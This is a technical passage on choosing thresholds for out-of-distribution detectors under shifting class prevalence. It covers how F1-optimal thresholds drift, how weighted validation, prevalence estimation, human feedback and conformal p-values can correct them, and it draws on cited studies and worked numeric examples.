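Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured the loss of calibration on 30 medical image tasks. They chose each classifier's settings on balanced data, then changed the class mix until the most common class was ten times as common as the rarest. Calibration error generally grew as the classes became less balanced. They also found that only one of 53 research works using the same datasets explicitly mentioned recalibrating the model.

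The cut-off depends on $F$, so it also depends on the other inputs that arrive. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an input with a 10% probability. If that is the highest probability in its batch, the best F1 rule flags it. In a large batch where every other input has a 50% probability, the best F1 is close to 2/3, so the cut-off is about 1/3 and the rule accepts the same input.

### F1 falls even at the best threshold

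In the bell-curve example, a detector's F1 drops from 0.84 to 0.08 when its threshold is tuned at π = 1/2 but it is deployed at π = 1/100. Retuning the threshold perfectly for the new mix would raise F1 only to 0.32. The change of mix therefore accounts for 0.52 of the 0.76 drop, and the misplaced threshold for the other 0.24.

When the ratio shifts in the opposite direction, the two effects can hide each other. A detector tuned at π = 1/100 has an F1 of 0.32 at that ratio. At π = 1/2, the same threshold gives an F1 of 0.48, so an operator tracking F1 would conclude that the detector was working well, even though retuning the threshold could have raised F1 to 0.84.

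In an example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, F1 falls from 79.1% to 55.7% when the share of positives drops from 50% to 5% and nothing else changes.

Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, generated a million synthetic data points for each of several shares of positives between 50% and 0.1%. Although they scored every dataset with the best possible model, F1 fell as positives became rarer. They don't consider this a defect in itself, because it reflects part of the difficulty of finding something rare. It becomes a problem when someone compares F1 across periods or places with different shares and attributes the difference to a change in the model.

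How much the mix matters depends on where one starts. Balayla (2021), in *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems*, holds the hit rate and false-alarm rate fixed and identifies a critical share of positives:

$$\pi_c = \frac{\sqrt{P}}{\sqrt{T} + \sqrt{P}}$$

F1 can vary by at most a factor of 1.5 when the OOD share π is above $\pi_c$, but it can fall towards zero when π is below $\pi_c$. The earlier detector, with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, has an F1 of 0.26 at π = 1%. Its $\pi_c$ is 19%, where its F1 is 0.85, and its F1 would reach only 0.95 if every input were OOD. Balanced test sets fall in the range where F1 changes little with π, while many deployments would fall in the range where it changes steeply.

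Fourure, Javaid and colleagues (2021) show in *Anomaly Detection* how easily someone could exploit this, even unintentionally. They trained the same type of model on normal examples from a network-traffic dataset and evaluated it in four ways. Anomalies made up about 20% of the dataset. Moving the anomalies left over from the training data into the test set raised their share of the test set to about 55%, and then reducing the number of normal test examples raised it to about 83%.

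| Anomaly share in the test set | How they set the threshold | F1 | AUROC | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | From the training data | 0.10 | 74% | 0.33 |
| 55% | To flag as many test examples as there are anomalies | 0.76 | 74% | 0.71 |
| 83% | To flag as many test examples as there are anomalies | 0.94 | 74% | 0.91 |
| 83% | To maximise F1 on the test set | 0.97 | 74% | 0.91 |

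The last column shows the F1 of a detector that flags every example, found by setting $T = P = 1$ in the F1 formula. The model's F1 of 0.94 is only 0.03 higher than the 0.91 this detector would get. In the first row, the model does worse than flagging everything.

Godau and colleagues tuned cut-offs on balanced data for 24 two-class tasks and found that they did not carry over when compared with the best cut-offs for each new class ratio. With the default rule of picking the more probable class, F1 on deployment data differed from F1 in development by up to 0.46 across the full set of tasks, and by up to 0.35 after recalibration. A later journal article, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), reports that such shifts severely affect calibration, thresholds and performance estimates across 30 tasks.

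A misplaced threshold can make one model look better than another. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) describes a case with diabetes data in which positives were more common in the new population than in the original. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, a new method appeared to beat the baseline by 0.089 in F1, with a confidence interval well above zero. The advantage disappeared when the baseline used a threshold chosen on the original data.

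### When OOD inputs look almost like ID inputs

Suppose the score carries no information, so that any threshold flags the same fraction of OOD and ID inputs. Then $T = P$, and the formula for F1 becomes

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi T}{T + \pi}$$

This rises with $T$ up to $T = 1$, so tuning for F1 leads to flagging every input, which gives an F1 of $2\pi/(1+\pi)$. Lipton and colleagues prove this and give values of 0.67 when half the inputs are positive and 0.18 when a tenth are. On a balanced validation set, a useless detector can therefore reach an F1 that looks mediocre rather than worthless, and that is higher than the 0.48 of the good bell-curve detector with its threshold at 2.47.

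Real scores usually carry some information, but for OOD inputs that closely resemble the training data it may be very little. The maximum logit ranked the most similar images in Gutbrod and colleagues' medical benchmarks slightly worse than guessing. The synthetic data of Siblini and colleagues offer a convenient model of a weak score, with two bell curves of standard deviation 1 whose means are only 0.2 apart. The AUROC is 56%. Applying the condition for the best F1 threshold to these curves gives:

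| OOD share | ID inputs flagged | OOD inputs flagged | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% | 0.67 |
| 1/6 | 76% | 82% | 0.29 |
| 1/100 | 10% | 14% | 0.03 |

Tuning this detector for F1 on a balanced validation set makes it flag almost every input. If it is then deployed where 1% of inputs are OOD, it will send almost all familiar inputs for review. With a completely uninformative score, flagging everything maximizes F1 at any OOD share. But when OOD inputs are rare, even a faint signal changes the best threshold. It then flags only the highest scores, and most of those flags are still wrong.

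Lipton and colleagues encountered the problem while assigning subject labels to biomedical articles. They chose a threshold for each of 26,853 possible labels to maximise the average F1 over all labels. Their method of compressing the text may have discarded the rare words that identified rare subjects, leaving the classifier with little information about them. It assigned several very rare labels, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. The best F1 for "Platypus" was about 0.0005, so its probability cut-off was half that. Poor results for such labels had little effect on the average F1 because it included thousands of other labels.

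Many OOD papers use macro-F1, which offers some protection against a threshold that flags everything. It averages in the F1 for the ID class, which is zero when every input is flagged. With an uninformative score and a balanced validation set, flagging everything gives a macro-F1 of 0.33, while flagging half the inputs at random gives 0.50.

### When OOD inputs become very rare

As π approaches zero, the required likelihood ratio at any fixed threshold approaches $T/P$, the average likelihood ratio over the ID inputs that the detector flags. If the likelihood ratio rises with the score, that average is higher than the likelihood ratio at the threshold, so inputs just above the threshold have too low a likelihood ratio to be flagged and the threshold must rise. The same argument applies to each new threshold, so the best threshold climbs towards the top of the score range.

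In the bell-curve example, when one input in 1,000 is OOD, the best threshold is 3.12 and the detector catches 13% of the OOD inputs. When one in 10,000 is OOD, the best threshold rises to 3.68 and the detector catches under 5%. So even a threshold tuned for the true share misses nearly all the OOD inputs once they are rare enough.

Scores with a fixed range behave similarly. Fourure and colleagues use a toy model with scores between 0 and 1 in which the density is $2s$ for anomalies and $2(1-s)$ for normal inputs. The condition then reduces to

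$$\frac{t}{(1-t)^2} = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

The best threshold is 0.38 at π = 1/2, 0.64 at π = 1/6 and 0.90 at π = 1/100.

Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, simulated scores between 0 and 1, keeping the score distributions fixed while reducing the share of positives from one in 100 to one in a million. For a moderately good model, the best F1 threshold rose from about 0.55 to 0.99. Solving Lipton and colleagues' condition for the same distributions gives a smaller rise, from 0.62 to 0.87. Sampling noise probably explains much of the difference, since the rarest setting had only about 20 positives per run. The best threshold for balanced accuracy also varied in the simulation, from 0.24 to 0.60, although it should not depend on the share of positives.

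Nikolopoulos also tested a model that predicts whether borrowers will default, removing defaulters from the test data to lower the default rate in steps from its natural 6.64% to 0.1%. The model's predicted probabilities did not change, but the best F1 threshold ranged from 0.16 to 0.71. The best F1 threshold for calibrated probabilities is never above 0.5, but these predictions had been calibrated for a population with many more defaults. At the lowest rate, only 42 defaulters remained, and the best threshold varied widely between resamplings of the data.

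The threshold moves in the direction the theory predicts, but the F1 formula printed in Nikolopoulos's appendix omits the missed cases. Its denominator is $2\pi T + (1-\pi)P$, without the term $\pi(1-T)$. Maximising that formula is the same as maximising $T/P$, so its best threshold would not depend on π. Under Lipton and colleagues' condition, which includes the missed cases, the best threshold does move with π in the expected direction.

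A small validation set can also push the threshold too high. Lipton and colleagues call this a winner's curse, because the threshold with the best validation F1 may have come out on top by luck. When the score is uninformative, the best policy is to flag everything. But if the highest-scoring example happens to be OOD, a threshold that flags only that example has perfect precision, and in a small enough validation set it has a higher F1 than flagging everything. At π = 1%, this happens with fewer than roughly 10,000 examples. Lipton and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs for each share of positives, with a million examples per run. As positives became rarer, the chosen thresholds shifted from flagging almost everything to flagging almost nothing.

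To stop the threshold drifting, Nikolopoulos proposes replacing F1 with

$$M = \frac{T}{\alpha P + (1-\alpha)}$$

where the institution chooses α according to its tolerance for false alarms. The formula for $J$ shows what this does. If $\alpha = 1-\pi$, then $M = J/\pi$, and both have the same best threshold. Maximising $M$ is therefore the same as maximising F1 for an assumed positive share of $1-\alpha$, whatever the actual share may be. The three values of α in the main tests, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50, correspond to shares of 90%, 75% and 50%. The threshold no longer follows the validation mix, but the operator still has to choose a share, or an exchange rate between misses and false alarms that amounts to one.

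## Can a tuned threshold be corrected for a new ratio?

If the operator knows the OOD share in deployment, they can correct the threshold simply by reweighting the OOD validation examples to match that share. Copying each OOD example in the toy validation set had the same effect as giving it a weight of 2, but the weight doesn't have to be a whole number. It could also be 3.33 or 0.2.

Suppose a validation set has 50,000 ID and 3,000 OOD images, but deployment will bring one OOD image for every five ID images. The 3,000 OOD images then have to stand for 10,000, so each gets a weight of 3.33. For a validation share $\pi_v$ and a deployment share $\pi_d$, the weight is

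$$w = \frac{\pi_d/(1-\pi_d)}{\pi_v/(1-\pi_v)}$$

ID images keep a weight of 1, and F1 becomes

$$F_1 = \frac{2w \times \text{hits}}{2w \times \text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + w \times \text{misses}}$$

A threshold that flags 1,920 of the OOD images and 2,500 of the ID images has an F1 of 0.52 without the weights and 0.68 with them. The operator computes the weighted F1 for every threshold and keeps the threshold with the highest score. This is the same as measuring $T$ and $P$ on the validation set and putting $\pi_d$ into the F1 formula, so it needs no retraining or new data.

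*Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) gives the same correction for precision and a reason to prefer it to collecting a test set with the right mix. For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, such a test set would need about 10,000 labelled healthy cases per patient. Siblini and colleagues use this correction to compute F1 at the same reference share for every dataset, so that scores are comparable.

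*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) shows how much the correction can matter. One detector had an average precision of 95.5% on two pools in which positives made up 100% and 82% of the examples, but its precision was 18.3% on a third pool in which they made up 10.5%. The formula predicted 17.7% for the third pool, but an operator would not have known the hit rate used in that prediction in advance, because it was measured on the same pool.

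If a detector outputs calibrated OOD probabilities, they can be corrected by multiplying their odds by the same factor. Moving from π = 1/2 to π = 1/6, for example, multiplies the odds by 0.2, which turns a probability of 72% into 34%. Godau and colleagues recalibrated medical image classifiers using the deployment shares and got the lowest probability errors of the methods they compared. Their results remained stable when the shares they used were somewhat wrong.

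### What the weights can't repair

Giving each of 3,000 OOD images a weight of 3.33 makes them count as 10,000, but the estimated hit rate is still only as precise as 3,000 images allow. If the true hit rate is 64%, the standard error of the estimate is 0.9 percentage points. With 30 OOD images, it would be 9 points, and each image would need a weight of 333, so one or two unusual images could move the threshold a long way.

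Having few ID examples above the threshold can also add noise. When OOD inputs are rarer in deployment than in validation, the correction raises the threshold to a level that few ID examples exceed. The best bell-curve threshold for π = 1/100 has a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, so about seven of 1,000 ID validation examples would exceed it, and the estimate of that rate would depend on those seven.

The weights also can't change what the OOD examples look like. If the OOD examples in the validation set are house numbers but the deployed model receives blurred X-rays, the weighted F1 is still the F1 for a set with more house numbers.

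### Estimating the share from the flags

Operators often don't know the deployment share, but they can count flags. Let $q$ be the fraction of deployed inputs that the detector flags. These are hits and false alarms, so

$$q = \pi T + (1-\pi)P \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \pi = \frac{q - P}{T - P}$$

In the bell-curve example, the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs has $P = 0.05$ and $T = 0.64$. If the detector flags 6.2% of deployed inputs, the estimated share of OOD inputs is 0.012/0.59, or about 2%.

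The estimate is unreliable when OOD inputs are rare, because it depends on a small difference between two larger numbers. In this example, about four-fifths of the flags are false alarms. Chance variation in $q$ alone gives the estimate a standard error of 0.4 percentage points with 10,000 deployed inputs and 1.3 points with 1,000. The false-alarm rate also has to be accurate. If the true rate were 5.5%, the estimated share would be 1.2%.

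A larger problem is that $T$ comes from the validation OOD examples. Suppose 2% of deployed inputs are OOD, but they are of a new kind and the detector catches only 30% of them. The detector then flags 5.5% of all inputs, and the formula gives an OOD share of about 0.85%.

This error makes the original problem worse. OOD inputs that are hard to detect look rare, and correcting for that apparent rarity raises the threshold, so even fewer are detected. If the new kind also follows a bell curve, tuning for F1 gives a threshold of 2.52 at the estimated share, compared with 2.25 at the true share, and the hit rate on the new kind drops from 13% to 8%.

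Repeating the estimate at several thresholds sometimes reveals the mistake. If $T$ and $P$ still hold, every threshold should give the same share apart from noise. In this example, thresholds of 0.5, 1.64 and 2.5 give estimates of 1.4%, 0.85% and 0.5%, and with enough data an operator would notice the disagreement. But the check would fail if, instead, 42% of the new OOD inputs scored like the validation ones and the other 58% scored exactly like ID inputs. The hit rate at 1.64 would again be 30%, but every threshold would give the same wrong estimate of 0.85%.

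### Re-estimating the share step by step

Counting flags discards most of the information in the scores. Expectation-maximisation, a general method for fitting models with hidden labels, can use every score instead. It alternates between two steps:

1. Use the current guess of π to compute each deployed input's probability of being OOD.
2. Average these probabilities and take the result as the new guess.

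The procedure stops when the guess no longer changes. In the simplest case, we know only whether the detector flagged each input, with $P$, $T$ and $q$ as in the first example. Starting from a guess of 50%, a flagged input has a 93% probability of being OOD and an accepted one has 27%. Since 6.2% of inputs are flagged, the average is 32%, which becomes the next guess. The following guesses are 19% and 12%, and the sequence settles at 2%, the same answer as the formula. The method is usually more precise with full scores, but it still takes the OOD score distribution from the validation set, so a new kind of OOD input makes its estimate wrong in the same way.

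One could try to learn the OOD distribution from the deployed scores as well, by fitting two overlapping groups to them. Zhang and colleagues did this with two standard clustering methods to predict a detector's AUROC without labels. The methods performed worse when the groups overlapped heavily or when one was much larger than the other, as happens when OOD inputs are rare. Zhang and colleagues' own method instead fits the ID scores first, using held-out ID images.

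### A lower bound that needs no hit rate

Some information about π survives even if nothing is known about the OOD inputs. The hit rate can't exceed 1, so $q \leq \pi + (1-\pi)P$, which rearranges to

$$\pi \geq \frac{q-P}{1-P}$$

With 6.2% of inputs flagged and a false-alarm rate of 5%, at least 1.3% of inputs are OOD. For the new kind of OOD input, the lower bound is 0.5%. The true share is 2%, so both bounds are correct, but the estimate of 0.85% was wrong.

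*Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) proves this bound for any classifier, so an operator can try many and keep the highest value. With finite data, the operator must first lower $q$ and raise $P$ by their margins of error, and those margins must hold for all the classifiers tried. Even for a single threshold, with 10,000 deployed inputs, 10,000 ID validation inputs and margins of two standard errors, the 1.3% bound shrinks to 0.3%. If the bound stays above zero, the operator can conclude that some OOD inputs are present.

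The bound assumes that familiar inputs still behave as they did in validation. If a dirty lens raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 6.2%, the formula would give a lower bound of 1.3% on the OOD share even with no OOD inputs. A change in the mix of familiar classes could have the same effect, because some classes raise more false alarms than others. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (2022) therefore estimates the new mix of known classes before it estimates the share of the unknown one.

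### Why no amount of unlabelled data settles the share

Blanchard and colleagues prove that any corresponding upper bound that is valid for every possible OOD distribution must be trivial, except in special cases such as a finite set of possible inputs. This is because OOD inputs can be arbitrarily hard to tell from ID inputs.

Write the distribution of deployed inputs as $D = (1-\pi)D_{\text{ID}} + \pi D_{\text{OOD}}$. Suppose an operator had unlimited data and knew $D$ and $D_{\text{ID}}$ perfectly. For any $\gamma$ between 0 and $1-\pi$, the same $D$ can also be written as

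$$D = (1-\pi-\gamma)\,D_{\text{ID}} + (\pi+\gamma)\,D'_{\text{OOD}}, \qquad D'_{\text{OOD}} = \frac{\pi D_{\text{OOD}} + \gamma D_{\text{ID}}}{\pi+\gamma}$$

Unlabelled data therefore cannot distinguish a stream with 2% OOD inputs from one with 10% OOD inputs, four-fifths of which look exactly like ID inputs. The same data is also consistent with π = 100%.

Blanchard and colleagues avoid this problem by defining π as the smallest OOD share that can explain the data. This equals the true share if no portion of the OOD distribution matches the ID distribution, a condition called irreducibility. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) restates their result in terms of the density of deployed inputs divided by the density of ID inputs. The smallest value of this ratio is the largest possible ID share. Intuitively, the method finds a region that OOD inputs never reach and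 measures how much less often deployed inputs fall there than ID inputs do.

This works with the original bell curves because almost none of the inputs with very low scores are OOD. It fails if the OOD scores are twice as spread out. The OOD density then never falls below 26% of the ID density, so the recipe counts about a quarter of the OOD inputs as ID and estimates a true OOD share of 10% as 7.4%. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) notes that the condition holds for two bell curves with different means if the ID curve is at least as wide as the OOD curve.

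Even when the condition holds, estimates of the share can converge arbitrarily slowly. Blanchard and colleagues construct an estimator that converges to the true share as the sample grows, but they also show that for any estimator and any sample size, there is some distribution on which the average error is large.

Later methods make the problem solvable by adding assumptions. In *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a density ratio model, which fixes the general form of the ratio between the classes' densities. They estimate the shares by expectation-maximisation and give confidence intervals, which account for sampling error but not for the possibility that the assumed form is wrong.

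Labeling a random sample is a more direct way to estimate the share of OOD inputs. If a person checks 500 randomly chosen inputs and finds 10 that are OOD, the estimated share is 2%, with a standard error of 0.6 percentage points, regardless of how the detector scores OOD inputs.

### Training on the unlabelled mixture

An operator who can't learn π may still be able to learn a better score from the deployed inputs. Blanchard and colleagues base their method on the identity

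$$\frac{f_{\text{deployed}}(x)}{f_{\text{ID}}(x)} = (1-\pi) + \pi\,\frac{f_{\text{OOD}}(x)}{f_{\text{ID}}(x)}$$

A classifier trained to separate known ID inputs from unlabelled deployed ones learns the left side. The ratio on the right is the ideal OOD score. For any π above zero, the two rise together, so they rank inputs identically. The operator can then set the threshold by fixing the false-alarm rate on ID data, which doesn't require knowing π.

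The share of OOD inputs, π, affects how much data the method needs. Errors in separating ID from unlabelled inputs can be magnified by a factor of up to 1/π in the rate of missed OOD inputs, which is a factor of 100 if 1% of inputs are OOD. If no inputs are OOD, the two groups are identical and the classifier can do no better than chance. For that case, Blanchard and colleagues suggest mixing in a few artificial random inputs, so that the classifier flags inputs that are rare among ID inputs.

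In *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022) adapted the idea to deep networks. Their method, WOODS, fine-tunes a trained classifier to accept as few unlabelled inputs as possible, while rejecting at most about 5% of known ID inputs and keeping classification loss to at most twice its value before fine-tuning. Training uses smooth approximations of these error rates. The detector applies a fixed cut-off of zero to the energy score, so training changes the scores rather than the threshold.

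The main test used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, mixed with 10% OOD images. WOODS missed an average of 11.5% of OOD images at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. The best method trained on ID data alone missed 59.6%. Classification accuracy fell only from 76.0% to 74.8%.

In that test the unlabelled mixture contained the same kind of OOD image as the test set. Katz-Samuels and colleagues also trained on mixtures containing a varied collection of 300,000 web images, and tested on that collection and on other datasets. The table gives the percentage of OOD images missed. Outlier Exposure is an older method that treats every image in the mixture as OOD.

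| OOD share of the mixture | Web images, Outlier Exposure | Web images, WOODS | House numbers, WOODS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75.3% | 62.5% | 74.5% |
| 10% | 72.2% | 55.5% | 71.7% |
| 20% | 65.4% | 49.9% | 71.6% |
| 50% | 53.7% | 45.0% | 69.4% |
| 100% | 44.3% | 45.6% | 62.1% |

WOODS helps most when the mixture is mostly familiar, which is the realistic case. Its performance also depends on the kind of OOD input, as the last column shows. In a 10% mixture, WOODS missed 0.5% of the OOD inputs when they were house numbers and 71.7% when they were web images. Its validation data also included a clean set of OOD images, which an operator with only an unlabelled stream would not have.

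Two later methods keep the same mixture model. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) describes SAL, which first picks out likely OOD inputs from the unlabelled data and then trains a detector on them. *Medix* (2025) uses robust statistics of the network's gradients and trains the detector and the classifier together.

### Updating the threshold with human labels

If people review the flagged inputs anyway, their decisions can steer the threshold. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, designed a system that keeps the miss rate below a chosen limit, 5% in their experiments, while flagging as few ID inputs as possible. (They count ID as the positive class, so the "false positives" in their title are misses here.)

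At first the system sends every input to an expert. Later it sends every flagged input and a random 20% of the accepted ones. Without that sample, nobody would find the OOD inputs that the system misses. Each OOD input found in the sample counts five times, to account for the accepted inputs that nobody checked. After each input, the system picks the threshold that flags the fewest inputs while keeping the estimated miss rate plus a margin of error below 5%. The margin has to hold at every threshold and at all times simultaneously, because the system uses the data to choose the threshold again after each input.

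The best threshold under this rule depends only on how OOD inputs score, so it stays put when the OOD share changes. The share determines how long the system takes to find it. On synthetic data, these are the average numbers of inputs before the system could accept anything without review:

| OOD share | Inputs reviewed first | OOD inputs among them |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,770 | 354 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 355 |
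| 5% | 7,054 | 353 |
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 354 |

The last column, the product of the other two, hardly changes. The system needs about 354 OOD inputs, so at a share of 1% the experts would first have to review roughly 35,000 inputs. Even after that, a strict limit on misses causes many false alarms if the score is mediocre. With the bell curves used earlier, catching 95% of OOD inputs means flagging 36% of ID inputs, however rare the OOD ones are.

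The guarantee holds only if the distribution of OOD inputs stays the same. To handle changes, Vishwakarma and colleagues estimate the miss rate from only the most recent OOD inputs. With a shorter window, the system detects a change sooner, but the estimate has a wider margin of error, so the system has to flag more ID inputs. In their experiments, they also used smaller margins than the theorem requires, which they tuned by simulation. The miss rate still stayed within the limit when the distribution was stable.

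*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) updates the score as well as the threshold. Whenever experts have identified enough new OOD inputs, the system retrains a small network on the classifier's internal features and then sets a safe threshold for its output. In tests with CIFAR-10 and an OOD share of 20%, it eventually accepted over 40% more ID images than threshold updates alone when both started from the energy score, but it took longer to begin accepting anything. When the OOD images changed from one dataset to another, its miss rate also exceeded the limit by more at first, because the new score had specialised in the earlier dataset. The proof covers a more cautious version of the system than the one tested, and it assumes that the experts are always right.

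### Updating the threshold from newly discovered classes

SHELS, a network that learns new classes as it encounters them, measures how similar an input is to each known class and flags the input if that similarity is more than one standard deviation below the class's average. In *Continual Improvement of Threshold-Based Novelty Detection*, Ejilemele and Mendez-Mendez (2023) replaced the fixed multiple of one with a multiple $\eta$ learned from data.

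The starting value of $\eta$ comes from leaving out each known class in turn, training on the rest, finding the $\eta$ that best detects the missing class, and averaging the results. After deployment, when the system detects a new class, it requests labelled examples, finds the $\eta$ that would have been best for that class, and averages this with the old value.

The test used handwritten digits, starting with five known digits and adding the others one at a time. The table gives the percentage of new-digit images detected, with $\eta$ in brackets. The last column is a reference value obtained by looking at the new digit in advance.

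| Known digits | Fixed | Updated | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97% (1) | 91% (1.56) | 94% (1.55) |
| 6 | 57% (1) | 68% (1.56) | 86% (1.17) |
| 7 | 28% (1) | 39% (1.36) | 66% (0.59) |

The starting value is almost perfect for the first new digit. After that, the best $\eta$ drops quickly, and the updated $\eta$ lags behind because its average includes the past. For the second and third new digits, the updated rule still improves on the fixed rule and classifies more known digits correctly. Results varied widely between runs.

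For these results, the search maximised the geometric mean of ID and OOD accuracy, which doesn't depend on the ratio of ID to OOD inputs. An alternative version maximised "total accuracy", defined as the average of the two. That wouldn't depend on the ratio either, but the reported totals don't match the definition. With nine known digits, the fixed rule's accuracies of 57.7% and 22.7% average 40.2%, but the reported total is 43.9%, which is close to the accuracy over all the images pooled together. If the search also pooled the images, its threshold would shift with the number of images in each group, as an F1 threshold does.

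### Updating without any labels

*OODD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the score during deployment without human input. The system keeps a list of the most unfamiliar-looking inputs so far and raises the OOD score of any new input that resembles them. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, it missed 24.7% of images from clearly different datasets, compared with 50.7% for the best competing method. It missed 57.0% of OOD images similar to the training data, slightly more than the 55.5% missed using the plain maximum logit.

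The quality of the list depends on the score used to fill it. If no OOD inputs arrive, the list will fill with the most unusual familiar ones, and later inputs that resemble them will look more unfamiliar than they should. The cut-off is still set to accept 95% of ID data. Because the scores change with the list, an operator would have to rescore the ID validation set regularly to keep the false-alarm rate at 5%.

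## Which thresholds can be set from in-distribution data alone?

Most of the corrections described so far need the OOD share, human labels or some knowledge of how OOD inputs score. Setting the threshold to accept a fixed fraction of ID examples, usually 95%, needs none of these. Unlike a threshold tuned for F1, this ID-quantile threshold stays the same when π changes.

For the bell curves used earlier, the 95th percentile of ID scores is 1.645. This gives a false-alarm rate of 5%, which the operator knows, and a hit rate of 64%, which the operator doesn't. These are the results for 10,000 inputs:

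| | π = 1/2 | π = 1/6 | π = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 3,194 | 1,065 | 64 |
| False alarms | 250 | 417 | 495 |
| Precision | 93% | 72% | 11% |

As π falls from 1/2 to 1/100, the same rule's flags go from nearly always right to nearly always wrong. A stricter quantile raises precision when OOD inputs are rare, but it also lowers the hit rate. At π = 1/100, moving the threshold from the 99th to the 99.9th percentile raises precision from 27% to 58% and lowers the hit rate from 37% to 14%.

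An operator who doesn't know π can still choose a sensible quantile by deciding how many false alarms are acceptable. If 10,000 inputs arrive each day and the staff can tolerate 100 false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 1% will keep the daily average at or below 100 at any OOD share.

The usual 95% is only a convention. *RAINPROOF* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) presents a detector for translation systems and chatbots, built on the assumption that no OOD examples are available. Its threshold is set to let at least 80% of ID data pass, partly because even a carefully built ID dataset can contain outliers. On the bell curves, accepting 80% of ID inputs would raise the hit rate to 88%, but would also flag a fifth of familiar inputs.

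### What the best possible rule would need to know

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, worked out the best rule for someone who knows the ID and OOD distributions perfectly. They consider a classifier that can either label an input or reject it. Rejecting makes sense if the input is OOD, but also if it is familiar and the label would probably be wrong. The best rule therefore combines two quantities:

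- $r(x)$ is the expected loss from labelling $x$ if it is familiar. If every wrong label costs 1, this is the probability that the label is wrong.
- $g(x) = f_{\text{OOD}}(x)/f_{\text{ID}}(x)$ is the likelihood ratio, as in the condition for the best F1 threshold, but for the whole input instead of its score.

They define "best" in three ways. (They count ID as the positive class, so TPR means $1-P$ and FPR means $1-T$.)

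| Model | Goal | Reject when | Where π enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-based | Lowest expected cost | $r + (\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_3)\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,g > \varepsilon_1$ | The weight on $g$ |
| Bounded TPR-FPR | Lowest loss on accepted ID inputs, with limits on the false-alarm rate and the miss rate | $r + \mu g > \lambda$ | Nowhere |
| Bounded precision-recall | Lowest loss on accepted ID inputs, with limits on the false-alarm rate and on the fraction of accepted inputs that are OOD | $r + \mu g > \lambda$ | The values of $\mu$ and $\lambda$ |

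In the cost-based model, $\varepsilon_1$ is the cost of rejecting an ID input, $\varepsilon_2$ the cost of labelling an OOD input and $\varepsilon_3$ the cost of correctly rejecting one. Suppose $\varepsilon_1 = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_3 = 1$, and an input has $r = 0.1$ and $g = 2$. Its score is 2.1 at π = 1/2, 0.5 at π = 1/6 and 0.12 at π = 1/100, so the system should reject it at the first two shares and accept it at the third. Changing π changes the weight of $g$ relative to $r$, so it can change the ranking of the inputs, which moving the cut-off alone cannot do.

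The bounded precision-recall model depends on π because its precision, the fraction of accepted inputs that are ID, compares the two groups. Requiring a precision of at least $\kappa$ is the same as requiring

$$1-T \;\leq\; \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{1-\kappa}{\kappa}\,(1-P)$$

If the system accepts 70% of ID inputs and $\kappa$ is 90%, it can miss up to 7.8% of OOD inputs at π = 1/2 and up to 39% at π = 1/6. At π = 1/100 it can miss all of them, because 99% of inputs are familiar.

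In the bounded TPR-FPR model, the best $\mu$ and $\lambda$ don't depend on π, the share of unfamiliar inputs, because π doesn't affect the TPR, the FPR or the loss on accepted in-distribution inputs. Franc and colleagues recommend this model when π is unknown.

Although this rule doesn't depend on π, it still depends on what the OOD inputs look like, through $g$. ID data is enough to set a threshold that meets the limit on false alarms, but not to estimate $g$ or check the limit on misses. There may also be no threshold that meets both limits. On the bell curves, for example, no threshold keeps false alarms to 5% and catches 80% of OOD inputs.

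A synthetic example from the same work shows how ignoring $r$ can raise the error rate. It has three ID classes, 25% of inputs are OOD, and the system must accept at least 70% of ID inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs. Using $g$ alone gives an error rate of 15.7% on the accepted ID inputs, and the best combination of $r$ and $g$ lowers this to 13.3%, although both have an AUROC of 88%. Using $r$ alone can't meet both limits. The gain was much smaller on real images. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, combining softmax confidence with a nearest-neighbour score gave an error rate of 0.652%, compared with 0.665% and 0.676% for the two scores separately.

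### Turning scores into p-values

A quantile computed from a limited number of examples is only an estimate, so a threshold at the 95th percentile of a sample may not accept 95% of future ID inputs. Conformal p-values take account of this. The operator sets aside $n$ ID examples, called the calibration set, and compares each new input with them:

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S(x_i) \geq S(x)\}}{n+1}$$

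The p-value is roughly the fraction of familiar examples that look at least as unfamiliar as the new input. If nine of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new input's score, the p-value is 10/1,000, or 0.01, because the new input is counted too. The detector flags the input if its p-value is at most α, the chosen false-alarm rate. With α = 5% and the same 999 scores, it flags every input that scores above the 50th-highest calibration score. Xue, He and colleagues point out in *Enhancing the Power of OOD Detection via Sample-Aware Model Selection* that a cut-off on the p-value is equivalent to a threshold on the score.

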